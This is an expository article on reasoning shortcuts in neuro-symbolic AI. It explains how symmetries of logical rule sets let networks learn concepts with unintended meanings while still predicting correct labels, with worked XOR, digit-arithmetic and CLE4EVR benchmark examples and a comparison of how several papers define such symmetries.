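# Symmetries of logical rule sets as a source of ambiguous concept grounding

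## How a network guided by rules learns its concepts, and why a symmetry leaves them open

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic knowledge, such as logical rules or arithmetic. In a common design, a neural network first turns a raw input, say a dashcam picture, into a few named discrete values called concepts, such as "red light", "pedestrian" or "digit 3". A rule set then computes the final answer, called the label, from these concepts. People write the rules by hand, and only the network changes during training. It usually has only the correct label for each input to learn from.

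Some rule sets let concepts swap meanings without changing any label. If a red light and a pedestrian both require stopping, a network can mistake each for the other and still stop every time it should. Such a swap is a symmetry, the mathematical term for a change that leaves something intact. When a rule set has a symmetry, the labels cannot determine which meaning the network gives each concept.

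### From an image to a label

The standard teaching example is MNIST-Addition, which uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images, the concepts are the two digit values, the rule set is addition and the label is the sum. For example, a picture of a 4 paired with a picture of a 1 has the label 5. The data doesn't indicate which picture is the 4, or whether either picture is a 4.

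Write x for the input, c for a combination of concept values (one value per concept) and b for the function that the rule set computes, so that b(c) is the label that follows from c. In MNIST-Addition, b(4, 1) = 5. The network is rarely certain, so it outputs a probability p(c | x) for every combination. The probability of a label y is the sum over all the combinations that lead to it:

P(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c with b(c) = y.

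*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this sum with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. For a given image, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. Three combinations lead to "stop": a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), both together (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) and a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The probability of "stop" is their sum, 0.92.

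Training adjusts the network to raise P(y | x) for the right label of each training input by lowering the average of the loss −log P(y | x) over the training set. The semantic loss, a well-known variant from 2018, uses the negative logarithm of the same sum as a penalty when training a network that also predicts the label directly. In both cases, if the right label is "stop", the loss depends only on the total of 0.92, not on how it is split into 0.72, 0.18 and 0.02.

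Developers could mostly solve the problem by labeling the concepts too. But someone would have to mark every light and pedestrian in the images, which is expensive, so most training sets have no such labels.

### Groundings, intended and unintended

A network's grounding is the correspondence it has learned between what an input shows and the concept value the network assigns. The term comes from the symbol grounding problem, the question of how an abstract symbol gets connected to things in the world. In the intended grounding, pictures of a 3 get the value 3.

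*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name reasoning shortcuts for cases where a model classifies all its training examples correctly through concepts with unintended meanings. It also proved that a network reaches the best possible likelihood exactly when, for every training example, it puts all its probability on combinations of concept values that the rules allow for that example's label. The intended grounding satisfies this condition, but others may too. Wrong concepts had already turned up in early neuro-symbolic experiments, but for a while most researchers assumed that the rules would prevent them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes a loose consensus that knowledge makes for good concepts and that any bad ones are accidents of learning.

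*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formalized this idea by defining a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that maximizes log-likelihood on the training set but differs from the true one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses the same definition. It excludes ordinary mistakes, because a network that misreads digits and gets sums wrong can improve with more training, while a network that has learned a shortcut already has the best possible score on the training set.

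One cause of shortcuts is too little training data. If the training set for addition contains only two pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9 and a 2 and a 3 with the label 5, a network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The sums still come out right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5. Two further examples are enough to remove this shortcut. A pair of 5s with the label 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. A 3 and a 5 with the label 8 then force it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2. When a shortcut comes from a symmetry, however, more data of the same kind never removes it.

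### Why the loss stays the same

A relabelling is a map that replaces concept values by other concept values. Call it a, and suppose it is one-to-one, so that no two combinations end up as the same combination. It is a symmetry of the rule set if

b(a(c)) = b(c) for every combination c.

In words, relabel any combination you like and the rules still return the same label.

From any network with probabilities p(c | x), we can build a second one by renaming the outputs. The second network gives a(c) the same probability that the first gives c, so its probabilities q satisfy q(a(c) | x) = p(c | x). The next step is to work out the probability that the second network gives to a label y.

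1. By the formula for label probabilities, the answer is the sum of q(d | x) over all combinations d with b(d) = y.
2. Since a is one-to-one on a finite set, every d equals a(c) for exactly one c. So the sum can run over c instead: add up q(a(c) | x) over all c with b(a(c)) = y.
3. Each term q(a(c) | x) equals p(c | x), by construction.
4. The condition b(a(c)) = y is the same as b(c) = y, because a is a symmetry.

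The remaining sum, of p(c | x) over all c with b(c) = y, is the first network's probability for y. The two networks therefore give each label the same probability on every input, so their losses are also the same. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, use the same re-indexing step to prove that averaging a network over all the symmetries of its rule set does not change its label predictions.

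The argument doesn't assume that the network is well trained, so the two losses match throughout training. The labels don't have to be correct either, since the two networks also assign the same probability to wrong labels. The losses match for any number of examples, even if the training set shows every possible combination of concepts a million times, as long as the loss depends on the concepts only through b.

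The ambiguity caused by a symmetry is a stronger form of a more general one. Marconato and colleagues show in their 2026 overview that whenever the rules send two different combinations of concepts to the same label, an unrestricted network can reach maximum likelihood with wrong concepts, even on infinite data. Such a network can output one of the two combinations whenever the input shows the other. This requires a network flexible enough to treat each combination as a special case, whereas a symmetry can be a single renaming applied to every combination, which much more restricted networks can implement.

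However, the symmetry makes the concepts ambiguous only if the architecture can represent the renamed network.

The derivation covers systems that add up probabilities. Other neuro-symbolic designs include Logic Tensor Networks, which grade truth on a scale from 0 to 1, and abductive learning, which works backwards from the label to a plausible set of concepts. These designs can give different results when the concepts are uncertain, but Marconato and colleagues point out that they all return the same label once the network assigns all its probability to a single combination of concepts. A confident network with relabelled concepts therefore predicts the right labels in all of them, so switching to another reasoning method does not resolve the ambiguity.

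A concept named "pedestrian" in the program can come to mean something else because the programmer supplies only its name, and the name does not appear in the loss. In ordinary logic programming, the programmer also supplies the meaning.

### Two bits, worked through

The smallest example has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the rule "exactly one is 1", called exclusive or (XOR). The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The same network reads each image separately.

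Suppose the network is partly trained and outputs "1" with probability 0.9 when shown a 1 and 0.2 when shown a 0. Its negated twin swaps the probabilities of "0" and "1" for each input, so it outputs "1" with probability 0.1 when shown a 1 and 0.8 when shown a 0.

Take the input (0, 1), whose right label is 1. The intended network gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the combination (0, 1) and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the combination (1, 0). Both lead to the label 1, so that label gets 0.74. The negated network gives 0.02 to (0, 1) and 0.72 to (1, 0), and the total is 0.74 again. The same thing happens on all four inputs (losses in natural logarithms):

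| Images show | Right label | Intended network's likeliest reading | Negated network's likeliest reading | Probability of right label, intended | Probability of right label, negated | Loss, intended | Loss, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
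| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

Both networks have an average loss of 0.297. With further training, both losses can approach zero, one network by reading every digit correctly and the other by reading every digit wrongly. The four inputs are the only possible ones, so no extra example could distinguish the two networks.

A network that treats the two digits as independent cannot stay undecided between the two readings and still solve the task. As van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, an undecided network would have to give each digit a probability of 0.5. Each of the four combinations would then get 0.25, and the two labels would get 0.5 each. To get the labels right, the network must commit to one reading, and in 11 of their 20 training runs it committed to the negated one.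 A network that processes both images together can get the labels right without committing. For a 0 next to a 1, it can put 0.5 on (0, 1) and 0.5 on (1, 0), which gives the correct label and still expresses the uncertainty about which reading is right.

If the rule is instead "both are 1", the label is 1 only for the input (1, 1). The negated network reads that input as (0, 0) and predicts 0, and it reads (0, 0) as (1, 1) and predicts 1. With the same partly trained probabilities as before, the intended network has an average loss of about 0.16 and the negated one about 1.45. The gap widens as the networks grow more confident, so training now clearly favors the intended reading. In the derivation's terms, negation fails the test b(a(c)) = b(c), because b(1, 1) = 1 while b(0, 0) = 0. Adding the bits instead of comparing them also rules out negation, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are different sums.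 All three tasks use the same images and network, so only the rule determines whether the labels can fix the meaning of a 1.

### Permutations, groups and orbits

Negation swaps 0 and 1, so applying it twice restores the original values. Such a one-to-one rearrangement of a finite set of values is called a permutation. The map that leaves every value unchanged is also a permutation, and it trivially passes the symmetry test.

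The symmetries of a rule set form a group, called its symmetry group. This means that applying one symmetry after another always gives a symmetry, and that every symmetry has an inverse, also a symmetry, that undoes it. Both properties follow from the definition. If two maps each leave every label unchanged, for instance, so does applying one after the other. With a shared digit reader, the group for "exactly one is 1" consists of negation and the map that changes nothing, while the group for "both are 1" contains only the latter.

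A grounding is a solution if it gives the right label on all the training data. The orbit of a solution is the set of all solutions that symmetries can turn it into. In the XOR example, the intended and negated readings form one orbit. Training on labels can narrow the solutions to that orbit but cannot distinguish between the two readings. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) brought this group-theoretic vocabulary to reasoning shortcuts. Xu (2026) remarks in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that one attraction of this vocabulary is that it counts two shortcuts as the same failure if they differ only by a symmetry.

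If every concept value occurs in the data, different symmetries turn the intended grounding into different groundings, so its orbit has as many members as the group, and all but one of them are wrong. In an example from Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, a network reads a single digit from 0 to 5. The rule gives 0 its own label, 1 and 2 a shared label, and 3, 4 and 5 another. A symmetry can rearrange 1 and 2 in two ways and 3, 4 and 5 in six ways, so the group has 12 members and there are 12 groundings with equal loss. Every symmetry leaves 0 in place, so 0 has the same meaning in all 12 groundings and the labels do fix it. The group can therefore also be used to find which concepts the symmetries affect.

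The count also depends on what the network can represent. If a single network looks at both bits of the XOR task at once, it could in principle map each of the four combinations to any of the four, which makes 256 possible maps. Marconato and colleagues count 16 that get every label right. Of these, 4 are one-to-one and hence symmetries: change nothing, exchange (0, 0) with (1, 1), exchange (0, 1) with (1, 0), or make both exchanges, which is negation. The other 12 merge combinations, for instance by reading (1, 1) as (0, 0) while leaving (0, 0) as it is. A shared digit reader has only four options for what to do with a bit: keep it, negate it, always answer 0 or always answer 1. The last two predict that the digits always match, which is wrong on half the inputs. That leaves the intended reading and its negation. Sharing the network removed 14 of the 15 shortcuts, and the survivor was a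 symmetry. (The same negation preserves the parity of any even number of bits, but with an odd number it changes every label.)

### Right labels, wrong concepts

Marconato and colleagues say that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue if all you want is accurate predictions that obey the rules, on the kind of data the network trained on. But people build systems with named concepts partly to get explanations from them, and partly to reuse the concepts elsewhere.

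The explanations are wrong from the start. A car that has learned to classify pedestrians as red lights will stop for a pedestrian, but its explanation will be a red light that isn't there. An engineer who checks only the car's actions won't notice the error.

Reusing learned concepts can cause much more dangerous errors. The negated digit reader made no errors on the XOR task, but it fails on two of the four possible inputs when used with the rule "both are 1". Marconato, Vergari and colleagues give a driving example in which engineers reuse a car's concepts in an autonomous ambulance and add a rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network reads pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance may drive on when there are people in the road, even though the new rule is sensible and the old training labels were all correct.

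Further training on a new task doesn't necessarily fix a corrupted concept. A network with a corrupted "red light" concept may learn to treat stop signs as red lights too when it is trained on a new rule about stop signs. Formal verification has a similar weakness. An engineer might validly prove that a vehicle always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is active, but if that concept responds to red lights, the proof gives no assurance that the vehicle will stop for people.

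## Which relabellings count as symmetries of a rule set

The definition so far lets a symmetry rearrange whole combinations of concept values in any way that keeps the labels correct. Researchers who compute symmetries usually look for something narrower. Some test a relabelling against every label, others against only one, and they differ on whether it must treat all concepts alike. On one benchmark, these choices determine whether symmetries connect all the solutions or hardly any.

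### One label or all of them

For a rule that adds two bits, negating both is a symmetry of the label 1, even though it is not a symmetry of the whole rule. Only (0, 1) and (1, 0) sum to 1, and negation swaps them.

A symmetry of the rule set describes a misreading that the network can apply to every input without getting any label wrong because of it. A symmetry of a single label gives alternative readings only for inputs with that label. For example, a network given a 0 and a 1 could read them as a 1 and a 0 and still get the sum right, but if it always swapped 0s and 1s, it would get the sum of two 0s wrong.

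Xu proves a simple relation between the two. Write Aut(b) for the symmetries of the rule set b, and Aut(y) for the symmetries of the label y. Then

Aut(b) = the intersection of Aut(y) over all labels y that the rules can produce.

To see why, suppose a relabelling leaves every label unchanged. For each label y, it sends combinations with label y to combinations with label y. Since it is one-to-one and there are finitely many combinations, it maps the combinations for y onto themselves, so it is a symmetry of y. Conversely, a relabelling that is a symmetry of each label cannot change any label. In the example, negation is in the group for the label 1 but not in the groups for 0 and 2, so it is not in the intersection.

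If a rule has only two possible labels, such as "stop" and "go", checking one of them is enough. A one-to-one relabelling that maps the set of "stop" combinations onto itself must do the same for the "go" combinations. The symmetries of either label are therefore exactly the symmetries of the rule set.

The relevant symmetry group depends on the question. If the training data cover every combination of concepts, the one-to-one misreadings that fit all the data are exactly the symmetries of the rule set. If the data contain only one label, any symmetry of that label fits them, because no training example has a different label. One-label symmetries are also the right ones for classifying a network's individual errors, since a wrong reading of one input only has to agree with that input's label.

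### How far a relabelling may differ between concepts

A position is a slot that holds one concept value, such as "first digit" or "color of the second object". A relabelling can permute the values at each position, and some relabellings are more restricted than others in how they do this.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino) uses a single permutation for all positions, so if 2 becomes 7 at one position, it becomes 7 at every position. Xu adds two wider scopes. The per-type scope has one permutation for each kind of attribute, so colors map to colors and shapes to shapes, but the colors of all objects change in the same way. The per-position scope has a separate permutation for each position.

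Each scope corresponds to a network design:

| Scope | Permitted relabelling | Network design that can realize it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | One permutation for all positions | One network that reads every position, with one set of values |
| Per type | One permutation for each kind of attribute | One network for each kind of attribute, which reads that attribute in all objects |
| Per position | A separate permutation for each position | A separate network for each position |

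For example, suppose a rule checks whether the sum of two digits is even. If one digit reader is used for both images and it swaps 0 and 2, it does so in both. If each image has its own reader, one can swap 0 and 2 while the other reads them correctly. The parity is correct in either case, but only the per-position scope includes a swap in one image alone.

When all positions share one set of values, every shared symmetry is also a per-position symmetry if both groups are computed from the same solution set. The published definitions use different solution sets. Takemura and colleagues consider only groundings that use each value exactly once, which requires as many values as positions. Xu shows by example that this condition can change the group. Let two positions take the values 0 and 1, and let the rule be "not both 1". The solutions are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Swapping 0 and 1 turns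 (0, 0) into (1, 1), which breaks the rule, so the swap is not a symmetry. But if each value must appear exactly once, only (0, 1) and (1, 0) remain, and the swap is a symmetry.

None of the three scopes allows permutations of positions, so they all exclude the swap of pedestrians and red lights, even though that swap never changes whether the car must stop. The only nontrivial permutation of a yes-or-no concept's values is negation, and negating one or both of these concepts turns some "go" into "stop".

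Position permutations also account for the four symmetries of the XOR task with a single network for both bits. These symmetries are negating the bits, swapping them, doing both, and doing neither. A network can swap the bits if it can assign either object to either position, but not if it always reads the left image into the first position.

Researchers in constraint satisfaction, the study of problems where variables must take values that meet given conditions, faced this question of scope earlier. In 2006, Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues distinguished constraint symmetries, which preserve the conditions, from solution symmetries, which only have to preserve the set of solutions. Both kinds permute pairs of a variable and a value, such as "n0 takes the value 3", so they can mix positions and values. Every constraint symmetry is a solution symmetry, but many solution symmetries may not be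 constraint symmetries. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, which Xu recounts, a problem with n variables, d values for each and a single solution has n! × (n(d − 1))! solution symmetries, because you can shuffle the n pairs in the solution among themselves, and likewise the n(d − 1) other pairs.

With four variables and four values, that comes to about 11.5 billion symmetries for a problem with no ambiguity. Only 1,296 of these are per-position relabellings, because each relabelling must keep the solution's value at every position and can rearrange only the other three. So a large symmetry group does not by itself indicate ambiguity, which depends on how many different solutions the group connects.

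### Four outputs, eight groundings

The main example in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* is small enough to work out completely. A network has four outputs, n0, n1, n2 and n3, and a grounding gives each of them a value from 0 to 3. The intended grounding gives n0 the value 0, n1 the value 1, and so on. The rules require that

n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3,

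and each value must appear exactly once. Eight groundings satisfy these conditions:

| n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 | How it differs from the intended grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | It doesn't |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 trade places |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 and 3 trade places |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both of these swaps |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 and 1 trade places, and so do 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 2 trade places, and so do 1 and 3 |
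| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0 |

The rules sort the values into two pairs that add up to 3, {0, 3} and {1, 2}. The symmetry group consists of the shared permutations that preserve this pairing. Such a permutation sends any two values that add up to 3 to two values that also add up to 3, so every solution stays a solution. Any other shared permutation turns the intended grounding into one that violates the rules.

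There are 4 × 2 = 8 such permutations. The value 0 can go to any of the four values, which determines where 3 goes. The value 1 can then go to either of the two remaining values, which determines where 2 goes. If you write 0, 1, 3 and 2 around the corners of a square, these permutations are its rotations and reflections. Applying them to the intended grounding produces exactly the eight rows of the table, so all eight groundings belong to one orbit.

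Takemura and colleagues explain the eight groundings differently. No rule connects the outputs n0 and n3 with n1 and n2, and they attribute the ambiguity to independent swaps within these two groups. But such swaps give only the first four rows. The other four also exchange the pair {0, 3} with the pair {1, 2}. The paper contrasts this example with another whose solutions form a single orbit, yet by its own definition of a symmetry, the solutions here do too. (Fixing the value of n1 would leave two groundings.)

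### The unexplained share

Solutions don't always form a single orbit. To measure how far they are from doing so, Xu takes all pairs of different solutions and asks what fraction of them no symmetry connects:

unexplained share = (pairs of solutions in different orbits) / (all pairs of solutions).

The unexplained share is 0 when all solutions form a single orbit, meaning the group is transitive, and it approaches 1 when symmetries connect almost no pairs of solutions. If each solution is equally likely to be the intended one, the share is the average fraction of the other solutions that symmetries cannot produce from the intended one.

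In the four-output example the share is 0, although seven of the eight groundings are wrong. A share of 0 means that all the shortcuts have the same cause, not that no shortcuts exist.

The scope can change the share, as a variation of the example shows. Drop the condition that each value must appear once. Now n0 and n1 can each take any of the four values, and n3 and n2 follow from them, which makes 16 groundings. A shared permutation cannot turn a grounding where n0 and n1 are equal into one where they differ. Nor can a shared symmetry turn one where they add up to 3 into one where they don't. The groundings therefore split into three orbits:

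- 8 groundings where n0 and n1 come from different pairs
- 4 where they are equal
- 4 where they are different but add up to 3

Of the 120 pairs of groundings, 80 lie in different orbits, so the unexplained share is about 67%. If each position has its own permutation, a relabelling can change n0 and n3 while leaving n1 and n2 fixed. All 16 groundings then form one orbit, and the unexplained share drops to 0.

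Permuting positions can also lower the share of pairs left unexplained. Xu measured this for a rule from Kandinsky, a benchmark of pictures with simple colored shapes, where each picture has three objects. Per-position relabellings leave 81.99% of the pairs unexplained. Allowing the objects to swap positions as well lowers the share to 44.72%. The second figure applies to networks that can choose the order of the objects, and the first to networks that cannot.

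### The dispute over CLE4EVR

The largest disagreement concerns CLE4EVR, a benchmark of rendered scenes. It belongs to rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. In the default configuration, a scene has two objects, each with one of two colors, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. The rule checks whether the objects match in color, shape and material, and does not depend on size.

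Takemura and colleagues evaluated their method on CLE4EVR, but their definition of a symmetry doesn't directly apply to it. The definition requires one set of values for all positions, with as many values as positions, but CLE4EVR has eight positions and ten values of four unrelated kinds. The other three benchmarks that Xu examined have the same problem. Two of them, the driving benchmarks, have 20 independent yes-or-no concepts, and no grounding can use each of two values exactly once across 20 positions. Applying the definition requires first translating the attributes into one set of values.

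Xu tested what looks like the most direct translation, which is to pad all attributes to the same number of values:

1. Number the values of each attribute from 0, in the order in which the configuration file lists them. The two colors become 0 and 1, and so do the two materials. Cube, star and toroid become 0, 1 and 2.
2. Treat colors and materials as if they also had a value 2.
3. Look for permutations of 0, 1 and 2 that turn every solution into a solution when applied at all positions.

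The six positions that the rule constrains have 12 solutions, one for each combination of color, shape and material that the two objects can share. A permutation that sends 0 or 1 to 2 would give some object a color that doesn't exist, so the only symmetries are the identity and the exchange of 0 and 1. This exchange simultaneously swaps the two colors, the two materials, and the cube with the star. It groups the 12 solutions into six orbits of two, which accounts for 6 of the 66 pairs of solutions and leaves 60 (90.91%) unexplained.

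Under the other two scopes, the unexplained share is 0%. Under the per-type scope, you can permute the colors, the shapes and the materials independently, in 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 ways. Objects that matched before still match afterwards, and for any two solutions, one of these relabellings turns the first into the second. Under the per-position scope, the two objects could get different permutations, but then some matching colors or shapes would no longer match, so the group consists of the same 24 relabellings.

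| Scope | Symmetries, without size | Orbits, without size | Unexplained share, without size | Symmetries, with size | Orbits, with size | Unexplained share, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 2 | 6 | 90.91% | 2 | 54 | 99.07% |
| Per type | 24 | 1 | 0% | 144 | 2 | 44.86% |
| Per position | 24 | 1 | 0% | 864 | 1 | 0% |

The per-type and per-position scopes differ once size is included. The rule allows the two objects to have any sizes, which raises the number of solutions to 108. If both objects share one size reader, relabelling its outputs cannot turn equal sizes into unequal ones, so the per-type scope has two orbits. Relabelling can do this if each object has its own reader, so the per-position scope has one orbit. The scopes disagree because the networks differ, whereas the padded result reflects only how someone numbered the values.

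The order of the configuration file matters because it determines which shape gets the number 2. With the order cube, star, toroid, the padded group never moves the toroid. If you reverse the list, the toroid can trade places with the star and the cube stays fixed. With the order toroid, cube, star, the star stays fixed. The rule itself does not distinguish between the three shapes. The 90.91% figure was the same in every order Xu tried, but which shapes were interchangeable changed. Under the per-type and per-position scopes, renaming the values only renames the symmetries, so the same real shapes remain interchangeable.

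A single set of values works if you tag each value with its attribute, so that "color: red" and "shape: cube" are different values. The symmetries of that set act exactly like the per-type ones. Padding fails because it makes a color, a material and a shape share the number 0, which forces them to change together.

The problem also affects other rules. Xu generated 5,433 random rule sets whose attributes had different numbers of values. The padded method found only the trivial symmetry in 97% of them, compared with about 62% for the per-position scope. Xu also trained 20 models on the CLE4EVR rule, using synthetic vectors in place of pictures, and collected 20,223 wrong readings that still led to the right label. All of them stayed within the intended solution's orbit. This was guaranteed because there is only one orbit, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation was correct. Under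 the padded group, between 78.1% and 88.5% of the same errors would have been unexplained.

None of this shows that the results of Takemura and colleagues are wrong. They reported 5,759 shortcuts for CLE4EVR among groundings that use each value once, and Xu explicitly makes no claim that this count is incorrect under their encoding. The 90.91% figure is Xu's, and it doesn't strictly follow Takemura and colleagues' definition. After padding, there are only three values for six or eight positions, so no grounding can use each value exactly once, and Xu had to drop that condition to get any meaningful result.

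Xu makes the narrower claim that the definition needs a translation before it applies to such a benchmark, that the framework doesn't specify one, and that different translations give different answers. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* mentions that its encoding keeps all eight concepts and uses four synthetic samples to represent the rule, but it doesn't explain how the attributes became one set of values. Xu could not reconstruct the encoding, so it is still unclear from the published description whether padding affected the count of 5,759.

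### When the rules are learned too

All of these symmetries assume that the rules are fixed in advance. Many concept-based models learn the rule layer together with the concepts, and then far more relabellings go unnoticed. For example, a network that negates its digits gets wrong labels from the rule "both are 1". If the rule layer can also change, it can learn "both are 0" instead, which makes the labels correct again.

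The same trick works for any one-to-one relabelling a, whether or not it is a symmetry. The layer only has to learn the rule b′(c) = b(a⁻¹(c)), which undoes the relabelling and then applies the original rule. Then b′(a(c)) = b(c) for every combination c, so the labels don't change.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, don't count this as a failure, within limits. They define a model as having the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and a one-to-one change of values within each concept, and if the rule layer undoes both. This permits per-position relabellings and permutations of positions, but not relabellings that mix several concepts. They reason that concepts in such a model initially have no names, so people have to work out afterwards which is which by comparing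 the model's outputs with labeled examples, and a match of this kind lets them recover the true concepts exactly.

For some tasks, learning the rules adds no ambiguity. Bortolotti and colleagues note that this is provably true of adding two handwritten digits. A model that learned both the digits and the rule from the sums alone reached a concept score of 0.99 out of 1 after matching.

Other tasks allow what they call joint reasoning shortcuts, where the concepts, the rules or both are wrong and no renaming can correct them. Their example asks whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. A model can replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, but gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed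 by an odd one. The original digits also can't be recovered, because all even digits share one value and all odd digits share another.

Learning the rules greatly increases the number of such solutions. For the odd-or-even task with digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. They also trained a model on the three kinds of pair without concept labels. Its label score was 0.99 on new pairs of those kinds and 0.01 on even-odd pairs.

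## Arithmetic rules and permutations of digit values

You can find the symmetries of a fixed, simple rule with school algebra. Suppose each input is two images that each show a digit from 0 to 9, and all 100 pairs of digits occur in training. Let f(d) be the value that the first image's network assigns to a picture of the digit d, and g(e) the value that the second image's network assigns to a picture of e. If one network reads both images, f = g. The rule leaves the digits ambiguous if a choice other than f(d) = d and g(e) = e also gives the right label for every pair.

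### Sums

With one shared network, pairs of equal digits are enough. As Marconato and colleagues note, two pictures of the same digit d have the label 2d, so

f(d) + f(d) = 2d,

which means that f(d) = d. Ten such pairs fix all ten digits.

Two separate networks have more freedom, because one can compensate for the other's errors. They need

f(d) + g(e) = d + e for all d and e.

Setting e = 0 gives f(d) = d − g(0), so f adds the same number, k = −g(0), to every digit. Substituting f(d) = d + k into the equation gives g(e) = e − k. The only candidates are therefore a shift by k in one network and by −k in the other.

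Digits range from 0 to 9, so k cannot be negative, since f(0) = k, and it cannot be positive, since f(9) = 9 + k. Therefore k = 0, and both networks read every digit correctly. Xu uses the same shift argument to prove that addition has no symmetry except the identity, even if each position has its own permutation.

The proof depends on the digits at the ends of the range. Suppose no training image shows a 0 or a 9. One network can then read every digit one too high while the other reads every digit one too low, and every sum will still be correct. For example, a 4 and a 1 become a 5 and a 0, which also add up to 5. A shared network can't do this, because it would have to read the same digit as both one higher and one lower.

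A network that processes both images together is much less constrained, because it can swap the digits. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues imagine a programmer who writes ten predicates for the left digit and ten for the right. The network may use the first ten for the right digit, and the labels would not reveal this.

If m different digit pairs have the same sum, a network that reads both images together can map each pair to any of the m, which gives m^m possible maps for that sum. Marconato and colleagues multiply these counts over all 19 sums and get about 5 × 10^78 maps that produce every label correctly. About 10^49 of these are one-to-one and therefore symmetries. If the network reads each image separately, only the intended map remains.

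A single sum also gives little information about the digits. Ten pairs add up to 9, and when the label is 9, f can be any of the 10! = 3,628,800 permutations of the digits, as long as g(e) = 9 − f(9 − e). Of the 19 possible sums, 17 come from more than one pair, and Xu found that for each of these, the label's symmetries can map any of its pairs to any other.

### Products

For a shared network, pairs of equal digits are again enough to determine f. The product of d with itself is d², so f(d)² = d², and f(d) = d because digits are never negative.

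With two networks, the counterpart of a shift would be for one network to multiply its digits by some factor while the other divides by it. The digit 1 prevents this. Two 1s have the product 1, so f(1) × g(1) = 1, and since both values are whole numbers from 0 to 9, both must be 1. When any digit d is paired with a 1, the label is d, so f(d) × 1 = d and therefore f(d) = d. Swapping the images shows in the same way that g(d) = d.

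Missing digits can make the grounding ambiguous for products too. If the first image only shows 2, 4, 6 or 8 and the second only 1, 2, 3 or 4, the first network can output half of each digit's value and the second can output double without changing any product. For example, a 6 and a 3 become a 3 and a 6, and the product is still 18.

Individual products, like individual sums, allow symmetries. In Xu's measurements, 32 products come from more than one pair of digits, and for 31 of them the product's symmetries connect all its pairs. The exception is 0, for which some wrong readings do not come from a symmetry.

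### Three yes-or-no questions

A sum is informative because it has 19 possible values, but questions with a yes-or-no answer show that this does not fully explain why it fixes the digits.

When the label records whether two digits are equal, a shared network's f only has to give different digits different values, since it always gives equal digits the same value. Every permutation of the ten digits does this, so all 3,628,800 are symmetries. Two separate networks have the same number of symmetries, because both must use the same permutation for equal digits to get equal values. Networks trained on these labels can therefore learn to tell the digits apart, but not which value each digit should have.

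**Is the sum even?** This depends only on whether the two digits have the same parity, meaning that both are even or both are odd. A shared network can permute the five even digits in 5! = 120 ways and the five odd digits in another 120. It can also exchange the even digits with the odd ones. This makes

2 × (5!)² = 28,800 symmetries.

Two networks can permute the digits within each parity class independently, but if one swaps the classes, the other must too. Together they have 2 × (5!)⁴ = 414,720,000 symmetries.

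**Is the first digit larger?** Here the only symmetry is the identity. With a shared network, f must preserve the order of the digits:

f(0) < f(1) < … < f(9).

Ten increasing whole numbers between 0 and 9 must be 0, 1, 2, …, 9. For two networks, a counting argument works instead. A first digit d is larger than exactly d of the ten possible second digits. Since g only rearranges those ten values, f(d) must also be larger than exactly d of them, so f(d) = d. Similarly, counting the first digits larger than e shows that g(e) = e.

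A shared network needs only nine of the 100 pairs for this: 1 and 0, 2 and 1, and so on up to 9 and 8, each with the answer "yes". By contrast, the equality question leaves millions of readings open even after all 100 pairs have appeared.

An equality rule treats 7 and 3 alike. A parity rule also treats them alike, but it distinguishes 7 from 4. In a comparison rule, each digit is greater than a different number of other digits, so swapping any two would change the result of some comparisons.

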